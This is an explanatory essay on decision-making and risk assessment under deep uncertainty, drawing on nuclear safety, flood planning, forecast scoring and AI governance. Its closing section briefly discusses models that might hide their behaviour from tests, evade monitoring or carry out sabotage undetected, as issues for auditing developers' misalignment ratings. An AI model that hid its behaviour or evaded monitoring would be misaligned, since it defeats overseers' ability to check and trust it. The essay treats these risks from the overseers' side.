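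The mean can come out too low if estimates that share the same error are treated as independent. Suppose that a system fails only if two identical valves both fail to open, and that the average estimate for each valve is 1.5 failures in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives about 2.3 in a million. But engineers estimate both probabilities from the same records, so if their figure is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. When Drouin and colleagues allow for this, the mean rises to 6 in a million. An operator who overlooked the connection could appear to meet a limit that the plant exceeds.

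The guidance deals with doubts about the model separately. Operators rerun the calculation with other reasonable assumptions to see whether any bring the result up to the limit. If any do, operators must explain why their proposal is still acceptable. They can also refine the analysis, change the proposal, or add precautions and monitoring.

The 2018 revision of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174) normally rules out a change an operator wants to make to its plant if it would raise the yearly probability of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000. In addition to this limit on calculated risk, the NRC expects safety margins to cover uncertainty in the analysis and data, and wants plants to keep several independent layers of protection. Operators should not rely too heavily on staff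 procedures to make up for weaker equipment.

Layered safeguards are useful because they can work even when the estimated probability of failure is wrong. If analysts have underestimated how often a pump fails, a second system can still cool the reactor, as long as the same fault or flood can't disable both. Numerical limits are harder to apply to AI, because reactor analysts have long records of how pumps and valves fail and AI developers have nothing comparable for their models. Institutions can require independent safeguards and a margin for error without such records.

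### Reversible choices, triggers and research

Reversible choices are most valuable when a decision-maker expects to learn more. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it if someone discovers a danger. It can't recall the model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because others may have copied them.

Starting on a small scale helps only if it would reveal the problem. In the earlier example of 100 reactors that might share a hidden flaw, a country could build five first. If the flaw existed, each would have a 10% chance of a serious accident over its lifetime, so the chance of at least one such accident among the five would be only 41%.

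Monitoring works best when officials agree on the response beforehand. Under Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for protecting London from flooding, the Environment Agency tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the flood defences instead of relying on one forecast of sea-level rise. It can bring work forward if these indicators change faster than expected. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

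AI developers have made "if-then commitments" to apply a particular safeguard when a model reaches a defined capability. Mengesha and colleagues criticize these commitments because developers set substantially different thresholds and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

Research is worth paying for if its result could change the decision. Take again the £100 million precaution against a £5 billion loss, which is worth buying if the loss has a probability above 2%. Suppose that one theory gives a probability of 0.1%, another gives 10%, and they are equally plausible. Without research, the government should buy the precaution. If research could show in time which theory is right, the government would buy it only if the higher figure were correct, and would otherwise accept an expected loss of £5 million. Its expected cost would be

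½ × £100 million + ½ × £5 million = £52.5 million

so the research would be worth up to £47.5 million. If the two theories gave 3% and 20%, the government should buy the precaution whichever was right. Research that only distinguished between them would then be worth nothing for this decision, however interesting it was to scientists.

### Three ways to choose a flood barrier

Different decision rules can lead to different choices from the same information. Suppose a city is choosing a flood barrier and doesn't know how far the sea will rise. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of construction and damage, in billions of pounds. *Regret* is how much more an option costs than the best option for the same rise.

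| Option | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low barrier | 1 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| Low barrier that can be raised | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| High barrier now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

An *expected-value* rule weights each cost by its probability. If the three rises have probabilities of 85%, 12% and 3%, the low barrier is cheapest, at £2.17 billion. If they are 80%, 15% and 5%, the barrier that can be raised becomes cheapest, at £2.55 billion. The main objection to this rule is that small differences in probability, which nobody can defend, can change the decision. For catastrophes, the decision can depend almost entirely on the probability of the worst outcome.

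Most versions of the *precautionary principle* require officials to act strongly against extreme threats even if they can't estimate the probability. Under a strict version, the city would minimise the worst possible cost by building the high barrier, however unlikely a large rise was. Phillips-Robins rejects the principle for catastrophic risks partly because it often fails to give a clear answer. For example, restricting research on dangerous viruses may prevent a laboratory leak but also delay a vaccine, so officials could invoke precaution against either danger.

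Some rules fall in between, such as one Bradley describes that averages the best and worst expected results, with more weight on the worst for a more pessimistic decision-maker. If the city applied this rule directly to the costs in the table, it would build the low barrier when the weight on the worst result was less than about 7%, the barrier that can be raised when it was between 7% and 60%, and the high barrier when it was more than 60%. Bradley objects that such rules don't specify how wide a range of possibilities to consider.

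*Robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, looks for an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. It has four main steps:

1. Planners list the options and decide what counts as failure.
2. A computer tests each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
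4. Planners change the options to remove those weaknesses, then repeat the test.

David Groves and Robert Lempert tested a southern California water agency's long-term plan against 450 possible futures. The plan became unacceptably expensive in 120 of them. In most of those 120, the climate became drier, less rain soaked into the ground and imported water became scarcer. The agency could then see which conditions to watch for and where to strengthen the plan, without first agreeing on how likely each future was.

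In the barrier example, a city that wanted a robust choice could minimise its largest regret, which would mean building the barrier that can be raised. But the answer depends on which futures the planners include. If they added an extreme rise in which that barrier cost £20 billion and the high one £10 billion, its largest regret would be £10 billion, and the high barrier would become the better choice. Choosing which futures to include can therefore affect the decision much as assigning probabilities would, but less visibly. Mengesha and colleagues report, for example, that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which biased the resulting list of capabilities.

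To reduce this problem for AI, they choose scenarios by a fixed scheme. For each type of threat, they define three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and include a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then rate which government capabilities each scenario would require and rank the capabilities under five decision rules.

In a pilot, most rules ranked capabilities in nearly the same order. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries usually came near the top. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. If the pattern holds, a government could start on the most useful preparations before settling how cautious to be. But the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe the results as illustrative.

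These rules don't help if officials have already left the catastrophe out of the analysis. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and events estimated to happen less than once in 100,000 years.

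### AI safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. These safeguards were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had this ability. The safeguards included filters on a narrow set of weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

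OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. It began a limited release two days later, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

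These decisions reversed the usual burden of proof. The companies had to rule out danger rather than wait for proof of it, so a weak test became a reason for caution instead of permission to carry on. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion within four weeks, but the evidence about biology has remained much less clear, as the inconclusive trial with 153 novices showed.

"Cannot rule out" is still a vague standard. Nobody can rule out every danger, so a developer needs to decide what probability is low enough to ignore. If it gives no figure, it could apply the rule strictly to one model and loosely to the next. Both companies also judged their own models and released them. They added safeguards because of the doubt, but these decisions don't show that either would cancel a valuable product over a danger it could not rule out.

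The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. They should proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that users might get around.

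The Code does not specify the size of the margin. It also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and reach different conclusions about the same model.

A developer could calculate at least part of its margin. Suppose a model in development would be too dangerous without new safeguards if it scored above 40 on some test, its score doubles every four months, and the next assessment is in six months. By then the score could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the developer should act when the score reaches 40/2.8, or about 14. If poor testing might also understate the score by a factor of 1.5, the developer should act at about 9. Multiplying several pessimistic factors can soon make a margin too strict to be useful, so the developer should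 publish its reasons for each factor. A regulator could then dispute the factor of 1.5, which it couldn't do if the developer said only that its margin was "appropriate".

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too quickly for them to prepare. Other technologies pose the same problem. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that a new technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

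How long a government can safely wait depends on how quickly it can respond. Suppose it needs two years to pass a law and train inspectors, and the first clear sign of danger would come one year before a disaster. If it waits for the sign, it will be a year late. If it passes the law and trains the inspectors now, it might need only a few weeks to bring the law's restrictions into force once the sign appears. The preparation costs money and may turn out to be unnecessary, but that loss is usually much smaller than the loss from restricting a useful technology on weak evidence.

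This approach doesn't work if no warning sign appears before the disaster. A government that expects no warning must decide on the evidence it has. It should then say openly that it is acting before there is proof, and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

### Whether people make better decisions

In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested the effect of uncertainty information on decisions. Volunteers played the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. Some volunteers saw only a forecast temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing.

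The volunteers who saw the probability made better decisions, salting more often when they should have and less often when it was unnecessary. They also trusted the forecasts more, and were less reluctant to act when the forecasts had larger errors. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the probability produced the best results. This is encouraging for catastrophic risk, because it shows that people can learn to take precautions against an event that probably won't happen. However, the volunteers knew the costs and had many nights to practise, whereas a minister may face only one decision about a particular catastrophe.

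In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser reported survey experiments in which national security professionals judged proposals for risky actions. Participants who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support the actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who saw verbal ones. This contradicts the common fear that numbers make leaders overconfident. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those who were worst at the task. The results support giving numbers to decision-makers and training the people who produce them. The proposals were hypothetical, so the results don't show how officials behave when their careers or their allies are at stake.

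Uncertainty can also make it harder for groups to cooperate. In a 2012 experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten could prevent a simulated climate disaster if their members together contributed enough money. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much they needed, but when they knew only a range, people contributed less and the groups almost always failed. Governments can agree on a precise target for action, such as a date or an amount of money, while admitting that nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. An assessing body should not invent a precise threshold to encourage cooperation.

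### Doubt as a reason for delay

People who oppose a policy can use honest statements of uncertainty to delay it. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to weaken support for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The group wrote that victory would come when "average citizens 'understand' (recognize) uncertainties in climate science".

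In early 2001 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had "likely" (a probability of 66–90%) caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. That March, President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol and would not regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. One reason he gave was "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions. He also cited the cost to the American economy and the exemption of countries such as China and India, so he might well have made the same decision even if the science had been certain. The case shows that politicians can use scientific doubt to justify inaction, but not that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty caused it.

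Uncertainty is often a reason to do more. Suppose the damage from warming grows with the square of the temperature rise. A certain rise of 3°C would do 9 units of damage. If there were an equal chance of 1.5°C and 4.5°C, the average rise would still be 3°C, but the expected damage would be

½ × 2.25 + ½ × 20.25 = 11.25 units

which is 25% more. Someone who uses the wider range as a reason to wait is considering only the better half of it.

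Officials can also use uncertainty to protect themselves. Someone who warns that a disaster "cannot be ruled out" will be right whether or not it happens. Decision-makers can make such a warning useful by asking the official for a rough probability and a recommended action.

Waiting is sometimes right, particularly when good evidence will arrive soon and acting would be hard to reverse. Anyone who asks for more research should say which result would change the decision and when it is likely to arrive. The decision-maker can also settle in advance what happens if the research is late or inconclusive. If a restriction would then take effect automatically, companies that want to avoid it have a reason to help find the answer.

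## Testing whether the practice works

An assessing body can define its risks carefully, record its assumptions and write a clear summary, and still give decision-makers the wrong probabilities. Testing whether its practice works requires asking four separate questions.

| Question | Method | A result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the body follow its own rules? | Check its reports against the rules | A Canadian intelligence unit put a number on 84% of its unconditional forecasts |
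| Do people who apply the rules agree? | Have several people grade the same reports separately | Single graders of intelligence reports were unreliable, but the average of three was fairly reliable |
| Were the probabilities accurate? | Compare forecasts with what happened | The Canadian unit's forecasts were accurate, mostly for events less than a year away |
| Did decisions improve? | Give randomly chosen groups different information | Volunteers salted roads more sensibly when they saw the probability of freezing |

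Compliance, accuracy and influence on decisions need separate checks, because graders may agree about a report whose forecasts turn out to be wrong, and a minister may ignore one whose forecasts are right. Compliance is the easiest to check, because it requires only the institution's own documents. Checking accuracy requires years of records. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are.

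### Whether graders agree

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to adopt standards for analysis. Directive 203 lists nine. A central office grades finished reports against these standards, but the grades are useful only if different graders would score the same report similarly.

In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and his colleagues tested this with 15 graders and 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The graders trained together for two hours, then worked alone with a detailed guide to eight of the nine standards. The researchers measured the graders' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the graders give each report the same grade and close to 0 if the grade depends entirely on who gives it.

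| Graders whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By a common convention, reliability below 0.4 is poor and above 0.6 is good. The researchers therefore recommend at least three graders for each report. When they dropped the standard about using charts and other visuals, the reliability of three graders rose to 0.76, about as much as it would have if they had doubled the number of graders. An organisation with few staff might do better to remove its vaguest standard than to hire more graders.

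The graders were humanities postgraduates. Intelligence officers might agree with each other more, but real reports are harder to judge than invented ones. Averaging removes only the quirks of individual graders. If all of them are impressed by confident writing, their average score will be reliable but still too high for confidently written reports.

Nobody has shown that reports with higher grades make more accurate forecasts. The National Intelligence University (2024) describes a continuing dispute over the standards. Some critics consider them too basic to contribute much, but supporters and many critics accept that they are better than what came before. The paper concludes that using them "raises the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling".

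### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. *Discrimination* is how well her forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

Suppose it rains on 30 of the next 100 days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster gives a 60% chance on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He gives a 10% chance on the other 60, and it rains on 6. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts discriminate between wet and dry days.

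The *Brier score* combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between each forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.15. An analyst can also split the score into parts:

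Brier score = base-rate variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on how common the event is, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second forecaster's score is 0.21 − 0.06 + 0 = 0.15.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied this method to 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts. In one, the analysts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit judged whether the events had happened. The result was

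0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

which is very good. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. For example, events they gave a 75% chance happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this afterwards by treating 75% as 90%, 90% as certain, and so on, which cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Assessors of catastrophic risk should not copy this correction, because it also turned every 10% forecast into zero.

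The study left out forecasts that were too vague to score. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20% had outcomes that the experts could not clearly classify. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous outcomes with partial marks, the score worsened to 0.090. When they instead included the forecasts without numbers and counted them as 50%, it was 0.097. Both scores are still good, so the exclusions don't explain the result, but they do show that much of an ordinary report can't be checked.

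Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian forecasts were hard enough to justify much optimism. About 96% concerned events less than a year away, and more than half received almost perfect scores. Experts rated the difficulty of the questions only after the outcomes were known, and hindsight may make a question look easier than it was. For example, if nobody dies in a clash between Chinese and Japanese forces in the East China Sea this year, someone who put the chance at 20% may still have been right about how close the two sides came.

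A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted words such as "likely" to numbers and scored 2,013 forecasts that used them. The analysts were again well calibrated and underconfident. The study found no evidence that their success was mainly due to easy topics, and the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest. These findings make the first result more credible for ordinary political forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, which hardly ever appear in such a sample.

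### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The Brier score barely distinguishes between a small probability and zero. Suppose that a disaster has a true chance of 1% each year, and that one forecaster always says 0% and another always says 1%. Their average scores will be

- for 0%: 0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0² = 0.0100
- for 1%: 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who calls it impossible will have an expected Brier score only about 1% worse than one who gives the correct probability. He will score better in every year without a disaster. There is a 37% chance that no disaster will happen in a hundred years, in which case he will finish the century with the better record.

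A *logarithmic score* penalises false certainty much more heavily. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. When the disaster comes, the forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, someone who said 0.01% gets 9.2, and the one who said 0% gets an infinite penalty. An institution that scores its assessors on rare events should therefore use a logarithmic score, or at least forbid forecasts of exactly zero. But until the first disaster, whoever said 0% still gets the best score, so the logarithmic score can't identify the better forecaster any sooner.

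Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. An analyst whose only error was missing the start of a world war could have an excellent score. A decision-maker can deal with this by combining an accurate probability with her own judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. If she instead asked analysts to exaggerate the probability of terrible events, she would no longer know what they believed.

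### Error bars in physics

Weather forecasters tend to be well calibrated, but people in most other experiments on judgement are overconfident. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that scientists, too, had consistently reported too little uncertainty in historical measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light.

In a set of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the values fell outside the 98% interval, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals in the median set would have needed to be about 60% wider to contain 98% of the values. Even that might not be enough, because very large errors are often more common than under a bell curve.

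Physicists can easily calculate the error from chance variation between readings. Estimating systematic errors is harder and takes judgement. These errors, such as those from a badly adjusted instrument, affect every reading in the same way and don't shrink with more readings. After many exciting results failed to hold up, particle physicists adopted the "five sigma" rule, under which they claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than about once in 3.5 million tries.

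Suppose a national risk office finds that a quarter of its 90% intervals for ordinary quantities, such as the cost of floods, missed the true value. It should then widen its intervals for catastrophes too, because those are unlikely to be better calibrated than the ones it can check.

### How long a clean record has to be

A record without disasters is reassuring only if it is long enough. Suppose that a type of accident has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

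(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 operations without a death, for example, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

To show with 95% confidence that a reactor's chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000 a year, an engineer would need about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so the world's roughly 430 reactors would take about 70 years to accumulate 30,000. This assumes that all the reactors have the same risk and that it does not change. The test is also hard to pass. If the true probability were exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of getting through 30,000 reactor-years without a serious accident would be only 5%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be 74%.

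American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. That record supports an upper limit on the probability of a core melt of about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, by the rule of three. The true probability may be far lower, but engineers who believe it is have to rely mainly on their calculations.

### The nuclear record

The world's reactors have had some serious accidents, so we can compare the calculations with the record. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* quotes the Ukrainian power minister as saying, two months before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, that "The odds of a meltdown are one in 10,000 years." The accident doesn't prove him wrong, because an unlikely event can happen at any time. The quotation also doesn't specify whether the odds are for one reactor or for all of them. If they are for one reactor,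 a fleet of 100 would average about one meltdown a century.

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and cores have melted in three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least three would be:

| Calculated chance of a core melt per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
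|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the Reactor Safety Study's estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore consistent with an average risk of 1 in 10,000, somewhat hard to reconcile with 1 in 20,000 and very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000. But the Reactor Safety Study covered American plants of the 1970s, while the worldwide record includes Soviet reactors of a very different design. A recent estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a new plant may still be right, because the record averages over many older plants.

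The answer also depends on which accidents people count:

| Definition | Count | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a very large release of radiation | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents in which a core melted | 3 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors whose cores melted | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France | 7 | About 1 in 2,900 |

The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, so it counts against an estimate of how often cores are damaged but not against an estimate of how often large releases occur. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. An estimate of how often reactors are lost should count all three, but they are not independent evidence, because the same tsunami disabled them. Critics of the industry sometimes add accidents at military and experimental reactors, and its defenders sometimes leave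 out Chernobyl because of its design. Either choice can be reasonable, as long as they also add or remove the operating years of all reactors of that type.

A count of accidents may also be the wrong measure. In a study of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017) found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the others combined. An assessor could predict the number of accidents correctly and still be badly wrong about the harm, which depends mostly on the largest one or two.

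### Substitutes for a record of catastrophes

When there are too few catastrophes to count, assessors can study *precursors*, events in which part of an accident happened but something stopped the rest. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a very similar sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

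American regulators now estimate how likely each precursor event was to end in core damage. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce five precursors, each with a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 5/500 = 0.01, or one in 100,000 reactor-years. An assessor can compare that figure with the original calculation without waiting for an accident. However, the 1 in 500 usually comes from the same kind of model as the original calculation, so both could contain the same mistake.

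Precursors are useful only if people report them, and Jackson and colleagues find that near misses involving AI are poorly documented. Experts at their workshop cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it. Without that protection, a company that reports honestly may face more lawsuits than one that stays silent.

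Assessors can also test part of a model. Suppose modellers of AI-enabled hacking estimate that AI raises novices' chance of getting into a network from 10% to 30%. A randomised trial can check that estimate. If the chance rises to only 12% in the trial, the modellers should lower their estimate and look for the same error in related steps of the model. They should write down the original estimate before they see the result, or they may adjust the model to fit and then claim that the trial confirmed it. The trial doesn't test the number of attackers or the damage they do.

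A third substitute is to score the model's short-term forecasts. *A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling* compares several forecasts from late 2014 of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa with what happened:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Total cases in Liberia after 10 weeks | 9,400–47,000 | Under 7,000 |
| Reported cases in Liberia after 12 weeks | 20,471–94,143 | 7,819 |
| Cases in Guinea after 6 weeks | 5,740 | 1,820 |
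| Cases in Sierra Leone after 6 weeks | 5,000 | 4,602 |

All four forecasts were too high, but that doesn't show the modellers were alarmist. An infected man had flown to Lagos, a city of 21 million, in July. If doctors there had not detected and contained the outbreak quickly, the forecasts could have been far too low. A frightening forecast may also lead people to prevent the outcome it describes. To allow for this, a modeller can publish separate forecasts for a weak and a strong response, and later score the one whose assumed response matches what people did.

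The critique also warns against treating a match with past data as proof. A modeller who already knows the answers can adjust the model until it reproduces them. Forecasting contests avoid this by hiding the answers. In one, eight Ebola models forecast four simulated outbreaks, and the average of the models did best overall. All of them did badly on an uncontrolled outbreak with poor data, the situation most like a catastrophe. In another contest, nearly three quarters of 22 influenza models did better than a baseline drawn from past seasons, but none of the seven seasons they forecast included a pandemic.

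### How forecasts about AI have fared

The 2022 tournament that produced such different estimates of human extinction also asked about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the AI progress that then took place:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
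| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they are not, because faster general progress would raise all four. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three. That is a good reason to give somewhat more weight to the specialists' views on AI progress, but not to discard the superforecasters'.

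Accuracy on short-term questions is a much weaker reason to accept the specialists' views on extinction. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A person can also be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep it under control.

The superforecasters did better than the specialists on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $4.50, and the specialists' was $3.50. Across all the questions with answers so far, both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not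 beat the rule that extends the trend. An assessing body should therefore always score its experts against simple rules as well as against each other.

The Institute has since started a regular panel of AI experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is preliminary because many of the panel's forecasts concern later years, but it is consistent with the 2022 results. A government that plans around the median expert's view of AI capabilities should therefore also prepare for faster progress. However, benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do in practice, so experts could be underestimating real-world effects by less, or even overestimating them.

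### Validating AI risk models

Nobody can show that a model of AI catastrophe is accurate without comparing it with actual catastrophes, which the model is meant to help prevent. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues held did not solve this problem. Data on smaller incidents help only partly, because sources differ widely in how much damage they report for cyberattacks, and standard databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to find attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

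The participants suggested checking a model's internal stability. Modellers can use sensitivity analysis, or ask different experts for estimates and see whether the same inputs still matter most. These checks can show that a model is fragile but not that it is right, because a model that omits the most important danger may still give stable results.

How much validation a model needs depends on its use. Suppose two models estimate the yearly damage from AI-enabled fraud at £1 billion and £8 billion, but both find that better identity checks would prevent more of it than staff training. A government can use them to choose between the two measures, but not to judge whether the damage will stay below a legal limit of £5 billion. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small part of the possible scenarios. A lower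 bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge those models with independent information. An organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues list assigning evaluators at random as a subject for research, since evaluators have less reason to please a developer that can't choose them.

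### An audit sheet

Someone outside an assessing body can rarely test its probabilities, but can still check the work behind them. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", having called it "very low" for earlier models. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A reader could examine the change with four checks:

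| Check | What to ask | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What event does the rating cover, over what period, and what probability does the word stand for? | "Low" could mean 1% or 1 in 10,000. The two ratings are comparable only if they cover the same event and conditions. |
| Evidence | Which findings changed the rating, and would the tests have caught a model that hides its behaviour? | The rating is a developer's judgement of its own product, so it needs the label "reported by an interested party". |
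| Assumptions | What must be true for the rating to hold, and what sign would overturn it? | A rating that relies on the model being unable to evade monitoring becomes weaker as models improve. |
| Outside checks | Who examined this particular claim, what could they see, and could they publish a disagreement? | METR's September test concerned the speed of AI research, so it does not count as a check on this rating. |

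Anthropic made a similar assumption about monitoring in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which relied partly on moderate confidence that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. METR reviewed that report and broadly agreed that the risk was very low, but its agreement does not extend to a more capable model. METR now has employee-level access to Anthropic, so it is better placed to examine the newer rating.

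The change from "very low" to "low" could have several causes. If the model has become more capable of harm, Anthropic needs stronger safeguards. If the model's behaviour in tests has become harder to interpret, Anthropic needs better tests. If Anthropic has changed what the words mean, the risk may not have risen. Readers could tell which cause applied if Anthropic gave a rough probability for each rating, even to the nearest power of ten, and named the finding that changed the rating.
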